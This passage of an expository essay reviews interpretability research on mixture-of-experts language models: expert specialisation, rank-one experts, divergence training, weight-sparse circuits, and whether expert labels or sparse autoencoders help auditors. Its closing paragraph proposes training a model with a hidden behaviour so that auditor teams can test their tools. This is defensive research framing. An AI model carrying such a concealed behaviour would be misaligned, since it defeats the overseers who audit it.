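| MoE with ReLU experts | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X (ReLU and new router) | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Most of the gain in coverage comes from using experts, and most of the further gain in reconstruction comes from ReLU. The new router adds only about 0.01 to each score. ReLU lowers both scores in the dense model, so sparse activity doesn't help in every architecture.

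As in the probing study by Herbst and colleagues, the MoE models also have more neurons to choose from, with 16,384 per layer compared with 4,096 in the dense model. Coverage counts only the best neuron for each property, so a larger pool can raise the score. In a preliminary experiment, a dense model with 8,192 neurons per layer reached a coverage of 0.53, higher than any model in the table. That model may have been trained differently, but the result suggests that width accounts for much of the MoE models' advantage.

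Yang and colleagues provide a useful outside test of Monet's claims, in which Monet scored low. They suspect that its shared pieces prevent experts from working independently. However, they scored neurons weighted by the router, so their results don't contradict the findings from selectively deleting whole groups of experts.

MoE-X predicts ordinary text nearly as well as a standard MoE. The smaversion had higher prediction error on three of four test sets, while the larger version did better on two and worse on two. When a language model described 1,000 random neurons, its descriptions were about as accurate for the smaller version as for SAE latents from GPT-2 Small, and more accurate for the larger version. These results support the content claim, but they don't show that the neurons in one expert belong together.

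### One neuron per expert

If each expert has only one neuron, there is no difference between interpreting the expert and interpreting the neuron. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* describes a model of this kind, with 1,024 experts in each of eight layers. Each expert is "rank-one", meaning that it reads one direction $d_i$ and writes one direction $u_i$:

$$E_i(x) = u_i\,\phi(d_i \cdot x)$$

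The router places tokens and experts in a 64-dimensional space and selects the experts whose directions are most similar to the token's.

Each of these experts has one input direction and one output direction by construction, as does every neuron in a dense layer. That does not guarantee that an expert represents only one concept, although Ternovtsii and Bilak call these experts "monosemantic by construction". In the toy model's pentagon, a neuron whose input direction matches one feature also responds to the two neighbouring features. An output direction can also promote several unrelated kinds of word. The router may prevent such mixtures by running the expert on only one kind of token, but that depends on training.

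The researchers' own inspection doesn't support the phrase. They looked at the ten words each expert promotes most and judged about 15 percent of experts to be clearly monosemantic. Another 8 percent respond to one kind of input and promote a different kind of output, such as verb stems and their endings. About 12 percent collect common tokens and fragments left by the tokeniser, and the remaining 65 percent are moderately polysemantic.

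The experts that clearly match a concept do seem to affect the output as expected. Blocking one expert for time words lowered the probability of those words by 34 percent, and blocking one for place words lowered theirs by 23 percent. Blocking a random expert had no effect, but this is a weak control because only 12 of the 1,024 experts run for each token, so a random one is usually inactive. Rewriting the place expert's output direction lowered the probability of place words by 46 percent on relevant prompts and changed nothing on control prompts.

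Routing also depends on context. For the word "bank", the router selected four experts in "muddy river bank" and four in "The central bank", with only one expert in common. Of the seven distinct experts, six (86 percent) were therefore used in only one of the two phrases. This example shows that one word can take different routes, but not that each route has a single meaning.

Even if each expert alone matched exactly one concept, a combination of experts could mean something else. A comment on *Interpretable by Construction*, a LessWrong post about a similar architecture, gives an example in which one expert alone means "dog", another alone means "cat", and both together mean "bird". The post's author proposes checking whether pairs of experts are active together more often than chance predicts. That test would also flag experts for flour and butter, which often occur together, so researchers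 would need to check whether later layers treat the pair as a separate concept. The author calls "interpretable by construction" a vision that the project has not yet achieved.

According to Ternovtsii and Bilak, a companion study found that five routing designs had statistically equivalent perplexity (a measure of prediction error in which lower is better), within a band of one point. If so, a designer could choose the router that is easiest to interpret with almost no increase in error. But the trained models in the paper on interventions differ by more than one point. Perplexity is 32.8 with an ordinary linear router, compared with 33.9 and 34.6 with two similarity-based ones. All of these models have fewer than 100 million parameters and were trained only on Wikipedia text, so the effect on error in a large model is unknown.

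### Rewarding separate routing

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models*, keep the standard architecture and change the training objective. Each training text has a label for its language or topic. For each label $a$ in a batch, they calculate the average routing distribution $\bar{p}_a$, then add a penalty averaged over all pairs of labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ED}} = \operatorname{average}_{a \neq b}\big[-\log \text{JSD}(\bar{p}_a, \bar{p}_b)\big]$$

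JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Suppose a layer splits recipes 60/40 between its two experts and chess 40/60. The divergence is then 0.03 and the penalty is 3.5. If all recipes go to one expert and all chess to the other, the divergence is 1 and the penalty is 0. The load-balancing penalty stays in place, so the model has to separate the labels while still using all its experts.

The researchers trained models of up to 15 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The gains with 49 labels were small. The largest model's average on seven multiple-choice tests rose from 35.6 to 36.7 percent, and the two smaller models gained 0.7 and 0.8 points. Guessing would give about 25 percent. Training slowed by about 2 percent at most, and running the model took about as long as before, so divergence training adds the least computing time of these designs.

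Li and colleagues tested specialisation by shuffling the router's assignments in one layer at a time. In most layers, shuffling raised prediction error more than it did in a standard model, so the experts were less interchangeable. But an expert that handled both anatomy and chess could be just as hard to replace, so the test doesn't show that each expert matches a single concept.

The labels also determine what the model separates. The 49 labels consist of 24 topics in English, 24 in Chinese, and mathematics. The penalty therefore encourages the model to send English and Chinese texts on the same topic to different experts, although standard models tend to share experts across languages in their middle layers. Mathematics has only one label, so the penalty does not encourage the model to separate algebra from geometry.

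### Sparse connections instead of experts

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, used small models without experts. They trained the models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages spreading a concept over many neurons.

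For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could do the task with the rest of the model frozen at its average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with similar prediction error. Deleting a circuit from the full model severely damaged performance on its task.

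The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects either kind of mark, and another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

In another task, the model tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause errors. A written label for an expert rarely allows such a precise prediction.

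*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the approach to single weights. It reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

These models support the idea that small parts can match concepts, but not the partition claim, because they don't divide concepts into blocks. Some neurons are still polysemantic, especially in circuits for harder tasks. Gao and colleagues also estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. They suggest that combining sparse weights with experts might make the approach more efficient and further reduce superposition.

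### How small experts can become

A common objection to designs like Monet is that matching each expert to one concept requires far more experts than is efficient. Park and colleagues give the example of PEER, an earlier design with separate one-neuron experts, where a million experts per layer would add 103 billion parameters to a model that uses only 1.3 billion at a time. Monet avoids this memory use only by sharing pieces among its experts and giving up the usual saving in computation.

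The reply is that commercial developers are already moving towards smaller experts and sparser routing. The layer sizes that Herbst and colleagues list for two standard models show the change, though both are still far from the smallest designs:

| Model | Experts per layer | Neurons per expert |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 14,336 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 768 |
| MoE-X (chess version) | 8 | 2,048 |
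| Monet (1.4 billion parameters) | 262,144 combinations | 16, shared |
| Rank-one experts | 1,024 | 1 |

From Mixtral to Qwen3, routing became sparser and experts became about 19 times smaller. Mankash and colleagues trained experts with eight neurons each, showing that much smaller experts are feasible with little extra computation, at least in a research model.

The trend therefore weakens the objection, but it doesn't show that commercial models will reach experts small enough to handle one concept each. Developers choose the size of experts for speed and accuracy, and may stop shrinking them long before that point. An expert in Qwen3 still has 768 neurons, enough to handle many unrelated subjects.

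## What the organisation of features means for interpretability

Experts in current models are too large to hold one concept each, but they might still be useful units to study. Herbst and colleagues propose them as a "middle ground" between neurons, which are hard to interpret, and feature dictionaries, which take a lot of compute to train. They argue that most neurons in an expert respond to one concept and that the router sends the expert related tokens. The expert as a whole should therefore perform a recognisable task that a short label can describe.

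The part of the argument about neurons can't support this conclusion by itself, because an expert can have a separate neuron for each of several unrelated concepts. The argument also needs the router to send each expert tokens that are related to one another, which Lasy and colleagues dispute.

### What expert-level interpretation assumes

Interpreting a model expert by expert works only if the model has few experts, each can be described briefly, the descriptions cover most of what the experts do, and each expert's effects stay within its description.

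If a model has too many experts, studying them saves no work compared with studying neurons. This isn't yet a problem for standard models, since even Qwen3-30B-A3B has only 6,144 experts. The number of experts also stops being a good measure of the work if they can't be described briefly, because describing each one then takes a list.

If the descriptions are short but incomplete, a researcher will know what each expert does most strongly and overlook the rest. Coverage is the share of an expert's total output that comes from tokens fitting its label:

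$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_{x \text{ fits the label}} g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert}{\sum_{x} g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert}$$

Suppose a label fits 5 percent of an expert's tokens, and the expert's outputs are six times as large on those tokens as on the rest. Coverage is then $0.05 \times 6 / (0.05 \times 6 + 0.95)$, or 24 percent. The label would correctly describe the expert's largest outputs but leave out about three quarters of the total output.

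If an expert has effects that its label omits, editing the expert will change those too. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish a component's direct effect on the output from its indirect effect through later layers. The logit lens, which Herbst and colleagues used to help write their labels, measures only the direct effect. For example, an expert might make the word "inventor" more likely and also change the token's vector so that the next layer sends it to a different expert. A label based on the logit lens would omit the second effect.

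Herbst and colleagues also acknowledge that superposition could occur between experts. Two experts that run together could then represent something that neither represents alone, and even perfect descriptions of single experts would miss it.

### How many descriptions a model needs

OLMoE has 64 experts in each of 16 layers, so 1,024 labels would cover all of them. RouterInterp describes each expert using 45 SAE latents. Because it assigns each latent to at most one expert, that makes 2,880 different latents per layer. The table compares these numbers with the whole dictionary and with the neurons:

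| Unit in OLMoE | One layer | All 16 layers | Reading time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 64 | 1,024 | 17 hours |
| Latents selected by RouterInterp | 2,880 | 46,080 | 768 hours |
| All SAE latents | 32,768 | 524,288 | 8,738 hours |
| Neurons | 65,536 | 1,048,576 | 17,476 hours |

(Lasy and colleagues trained SAEs for only four layers, so the totals for latents assume that the other layers would need dictionaries of the same size.)

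An auditor would again be working from a list of features rather than experts, though the list is much shorter than the full dictionary. RouterInterp merges the 45 latents into one text per expert, so the auditor would still read 1,024 texts, but those texts get longer as the method uses more latents. Lasy and colleagues suggest compressing them or replacing them with interactive displays.

The shorter list also covers only about 9 percent of a layer's latents, which RouterInterp selects because they help explain routing. A latent that doesn't influence the router can still affect what an expert computes, because the expert receives the token's whole vector.

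### What an auditor can infer from a silent expert

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether OLMoE used legal reasoning in an answer, and finds that the expert labelled "Patent/Legal citations" never ran on the answer's tokens. An expert that doesn't run contributes exactly zero, so its weights played no part in processing those tokens. But if it ran on earlier tokens in the prompt, attention could have carried its results into the answer.

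Even if the expert was inactive throughout, the model may still have reasoned about law. Herbst and colleagues report that this expert operates mostly in legal and patent documents and promotes words such as "patents", "applications" and "inventor". If a tenant asks whether a landlord may keep a deposit, the answer will probably contain no such words.

Silence is informative only if the expert usually runs when the model reasons about law. Say that 10 percent of answers involve legal reasoning, and that the expert runs in 70 percent of those and 20 percent of the others. If it is silent, the probability of legal reasoning falls to

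$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.30}{0.10 \times 0.30 + 0.90 \times 0.80} = 0.04$$

That is below 10 percent but not zero. The auditor also needs to know the 70 and 20 percent rates, which a label doesn't provide.

RouterInterp's precision gives some idea of how unreliable it might be to infer that a concept is absent because its expert didn't run. In gpt-oss-20b, the average precision was 0.47. This means that, on average, an expert had not run anywhere in 53 percent of the passages that the scoring model judged to match its description. Some of these mismatches are scoring errors, and the figure depends on the test's 15 percent share of positive passages. Still, text that fits an expert's description often doesn't go to that expert.

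SAE latents have the same weakness. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a latent in the dense model Gemma-2-9B that detects the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When they translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the latent didn't respond to the French phrase at all. An auditor who relied on this latent would have missed mentions of living rooms in French text.

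### What an auditor can infer from removing an expert

If the auditor removes the legal expert and the model starts failing legal questions, other experts may still hold the same knowledge in a form that these questions don't reach. The model may also have become less likely to use legal language without losing the ability to reason about law, just as a version of Monet without its Python experts answered a Python exercise in another language.

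The number of questions matters too. If the model fails all 300, its true success rate on questions of that kind could still be about 1 percent, and it might do better on questions worded differently. This is a serious limitation when the auditor wants to show that a dangerous ability is gone, since a rare success may be enough to cause harm.

An auditor can be more confident about positive findings. If removing the expert changes a particular answer and removing matched experts doesn't, the expert contributed to that answer. Herbst and colleagues recommend checking labels by removing experts and testing unfamiliar kinds of text, and advise against relying on interpretability alone to guarantee safety.

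Sharkey and colleagues give another reason to distrust labels based on the examples that activate a component most strongly. They cite a 2021 study of BERT, an earlier language model, in which people gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. Such examples can also yield plausible explanations for arbitrary directions. A useful control would be to run the labelling process on random mixtures of experts' outputs. If those labels scored nearly as well as the real ones, we could learn little about experts from high scores.

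### Grouping by topic or by processing

An expert that handles tokens from seemingly unrelated topics may still have a consistent function. Lasy and colleagues suggest that experts may group tokens that need similar processing, but they leave testing this to future work.

If this is right, the experts a token goes to should depend on the operation it needs rather than on its topic. Some of Herbst and colleagues' examples fit this prediction. For instance, an expert in ERNIE responds to "and" in phrases such as "boots and the like" and promotes "like" and "alike", whatever the subject. Other examples are better explained by topic. One expert in Qwen3 responds to the administrative geography of Iran and promotes place names and the stock phrases of census reports.

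The paths that Ye and colleagues found fit both explanations. "Overseas" and its Chinese translations share a meaning and probably need much the same processing, while the uses of the colon differ in both function and surrounding text.

To separate the two explanations, an experiment has to vary topic and operation independently. Researchers could write four kinds of prompt, each after a paragraph about either medicine or electronics:

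- "The nurse filed the scans (and the results", where the model should close the bracket
- "The nurse said that the results", where it should produce a verb
- "The engineer filed the diagrams (and the results", where it should close the bracket
- "The engineer said that the results", where it should produce a verb

All four end with "the results", so neither the current token nor the previous one can explain a difference in routing. The researchers would keep only prompts on which the model gives the intended continuation a high probability, then measure how often each expert runs at the last token. Three invented experts show the possible patterns:

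| Expert groups tokens by | Medicine, bracket | Medicine, verb | Electronics, bracket | Electronics, verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Topic | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Neither | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The third expert runs on 25 percent of medical prompts, and on the same share of electronics, bracket and verb prompts. A study that looked only at topics, or only at operations, would find no specialisation, although the expert runs far more often on two of the four combinations of topic and operation. A real experiment would need many topics and operations, since an expert could run more often on one of these by chance.

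Routing alone wouldn't show that an expert performs the same operation for both topics. To test this, the researchers could substitute the first expert's output on a medical bracket prompt into the matching electronics prompt. If the operation is the same, the model should still close the bracket. If the substitution makes medical words more likely, the expert's output also depends on the topic.

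Testing the hypothesis requires stating it precisely. Lasy and colleagues define inputs as functionally similar if they need similar transformations, but also suggest that a single expert may apply several unrelated operations to different inputs. This suggestion is hard to refute, because any mixture of inputs could count as needing that expert's mixture of operations. Choosing the operations in advance, as in this experiment, avoids the problem.

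### The dispute over feature dictionaries

SAE latents are the obvious alternative if experts are too coarse, but researchers disagree about how useful they are. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs improve probes on 113 datasets, whose tasks included recognising basketball players' names and judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

Their method imitates a practitioner who picks whichever of several kinds of probe does best on validation data. They measured whether adding SAE probes to the choices improved the test score. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score would fall slightly. SAEs gave no overall advantage when data were scarce or when one class was much rarer than the other. In direct comparisons, SAE probes also did worse than ordinary logistic regression when trained on mislabelled data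 or tested on unfamiliar kinds of text.

A weak comparison can easily favour SAEs. When Kantamneni and colleagues let SAE probes use every token in a text but limited the other probes to the last token, SAE probes won on 19.6 percent of the datasets they tested. This fell to 8.7 percent when they gave the other probes a good way to use every token too. They don't reject SAEs altogether, because probing is only one use, and they note that even a perfect list of a model's features might help probes only a little.

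*AxBench* (2025) reports similar results for detecting concepts and steering toward them. Its steering test requires a model to work a chosen concept into a fluent answer to an unrelated request. According to *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025), prompting and fine-tuning both beat SAEs at this task, and four simpler methods beat them at detection.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly disputes the steering result. It reports that SAEs come close to the benchmark's reference score for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, when a supervised process selects and labels the latents. This suggests that SAEs contain good steering directions that earlier selection methods missed. But because the process is supervised, the result mainly supports using SAEs for concepts the researcher already has in mind.

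Peng and colleagues try to reconcile the positive and negative results by arguing that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. If researchers already know what concept to look for, they can train a probe on the model's original activations, which contain more information than an SAE's reconstruction of them. If they don't know, a probe has nothing to train on, while an SAE provides a list of candidates.

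In a 2025 study of how a language model writes rhyming couplets, a latent for "rabbit" was active after a first line ending in "grab it", before the model had written any of the second line. This suggested that the model plans its rhymes, and interventions confirmed it. Few researchers would have thought to train a probe for "rabbit" at that point in the text.

The same distinction applies when SAEs are used to study routing. A router is a linear readout, so a linear probe on the vector it receives can predict its choices almost perfectly, as Ye and colleagues found. SAEs aren't needed for that prediction, but they can suggest what the tokens sent to an expert have in common, such as injuries and electronic components, which researchers would be unlikely to propose in advance.

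Auditors have both discovery tasks, such as looking for an unexpected function in an expert, and detection tasks, such as monitoring every answer for legal reasoning. A direct probe is probably better for detection, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone who considers detection more important could reasonably remain unconvinced by SAEs.

Failing to discover a feature also doesn't show that the model lacks it. Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs trained on pretraining text generally lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had them. An auditor who searched only the pretraining-text SAEs might wrongly conclude that the model had no refusal feature.

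### Training dictionaries on mixture-of-experts models

Lasy and colleagues trained each of their OLMoE dictionaries on 100 million tokens of activations. The residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, so a dictionary with 32,768 latents has about 134 million weights. That is fewer than the roughly 400 million in the layer's 64 experts, although Sharkey and colleagues note that a dictionary typically has more parameters than the layer it describes. For gpt-oss-20b, Lasy and colleagues used existing dictionaries with 131,072 latents, each with about 755 million weights. Dictionaries of this size for all 24 layers would have about 18 billion weights in total, nearly as many as the model itself.

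These dictionaries describe the residual stream, so they can help explain why the router selects an expert but not what happens inside that expert. Sharkey and colleagues make the general point that SAEs describe the inputs and outputs of a network's mechanisms, not the mechanisms themselves. A researcher could instead train a separate dictionary on each expert's neurons, but OLMoE would need 1,024 dictionaries. With even routing, each expert receives an eighth of all tokens, so collecting 100 million tokens for every expert would require running about 800 million through the model.

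Routing also makes reconstruction errors more troublesome. In the earlier four-expert example, changing the token from (2, 0.51) to (2, 0.49) replaced one expert with another, so an error of only 0.02 in an SAE's reconstruction could cause a different expert to run. In a dense layer, an error that small would usually change the output only slightly.

The errors in practice are much larger than that. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers inserted reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents into GPT-4. GPT-4's prediction error rose to that of a model trained with 10 percent as much computation.

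### Searching a dictionary by group

Groups of features could make a large dictionary quicker to search. If OLMoE's 32,768 latents formed 64 equal groups with accurate descriptions, a researcher looking for one concept could read the 64 group descriptions and then the descriptions of the 512 latents in the right group. That is 576 descriptions, about 57 times fewer than in the whole dictionary.

The saving shrinks if related latents are scattered. If latents for the concept were spread over eight groups, the researcher would need to read $64 + 8 \times 512 = 4{,}160$ descriptions. A group of unrelated latents is also harder to describe, and a short summary might omit the concept. Experts would make poor groups for this purpose if their latents are as varied as Lasy and colleagues found.

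Li, Michaud and colleagues found that latents in a dense model form lobes, which are groups that fire in the same documents. These lobes are more coherent but very broad. With three equal lobes, a researcher looking for a concept would still have to read a third of the dictionary. If the concept has an obvious name, searching the latents' descriptions would be easier and wouldn't require groups. Groups would help more when a concept has no obvious name and the researcher has to browse.

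Sharkey and colleagues give a further reason to study how features relate to each other. An SAE produces an unordered list of features, but their arrangement in space seems to reflect their meaning and function. A list with some local structure may be enough for a researcher who needs to know only how each feature relates to its neighbours, but current methods may face a fundamental problem if understanding the model requires the relationships among all its features.

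### Architectures that come with divisions

Sharkey and colleagues doubt that a network's architectural parts are its natural units. Individual neurons and attention heads respond to unrelated things, and some representations appear to span several layers. They are more hopeful about models designed to be easier to take apart, and say experts may become individually interpretable if there are enough of them and few enough run at once. But they add that many attempts to make activations interpretable have reduced performance too much and left some superposition in place. For example, training might give an expert a narrower set of inputs while its neurons continue to mix concepts.

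*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of interpretable designs, divides the alternatives to standard MoE models into those that make each expert sparser or simpler, those that use much smaller experts, and those that align routing with meaning.

Sharkey and colleagues recommend judging any such method by whether it helps people do a useful task better than other methods do. To test expert labels this way, researchers could train an MoE model to have a hidden behaviour and give several teams of auditors the same number of hours to find it. One team would have expert labels, another an SAE dictionary, and a third only probes and the ability to prompt the model. If the team with expert labels found the behaviour no more often than the team with probes, the labels would be of little use for this kind of audit, however well they score on held-out passages.
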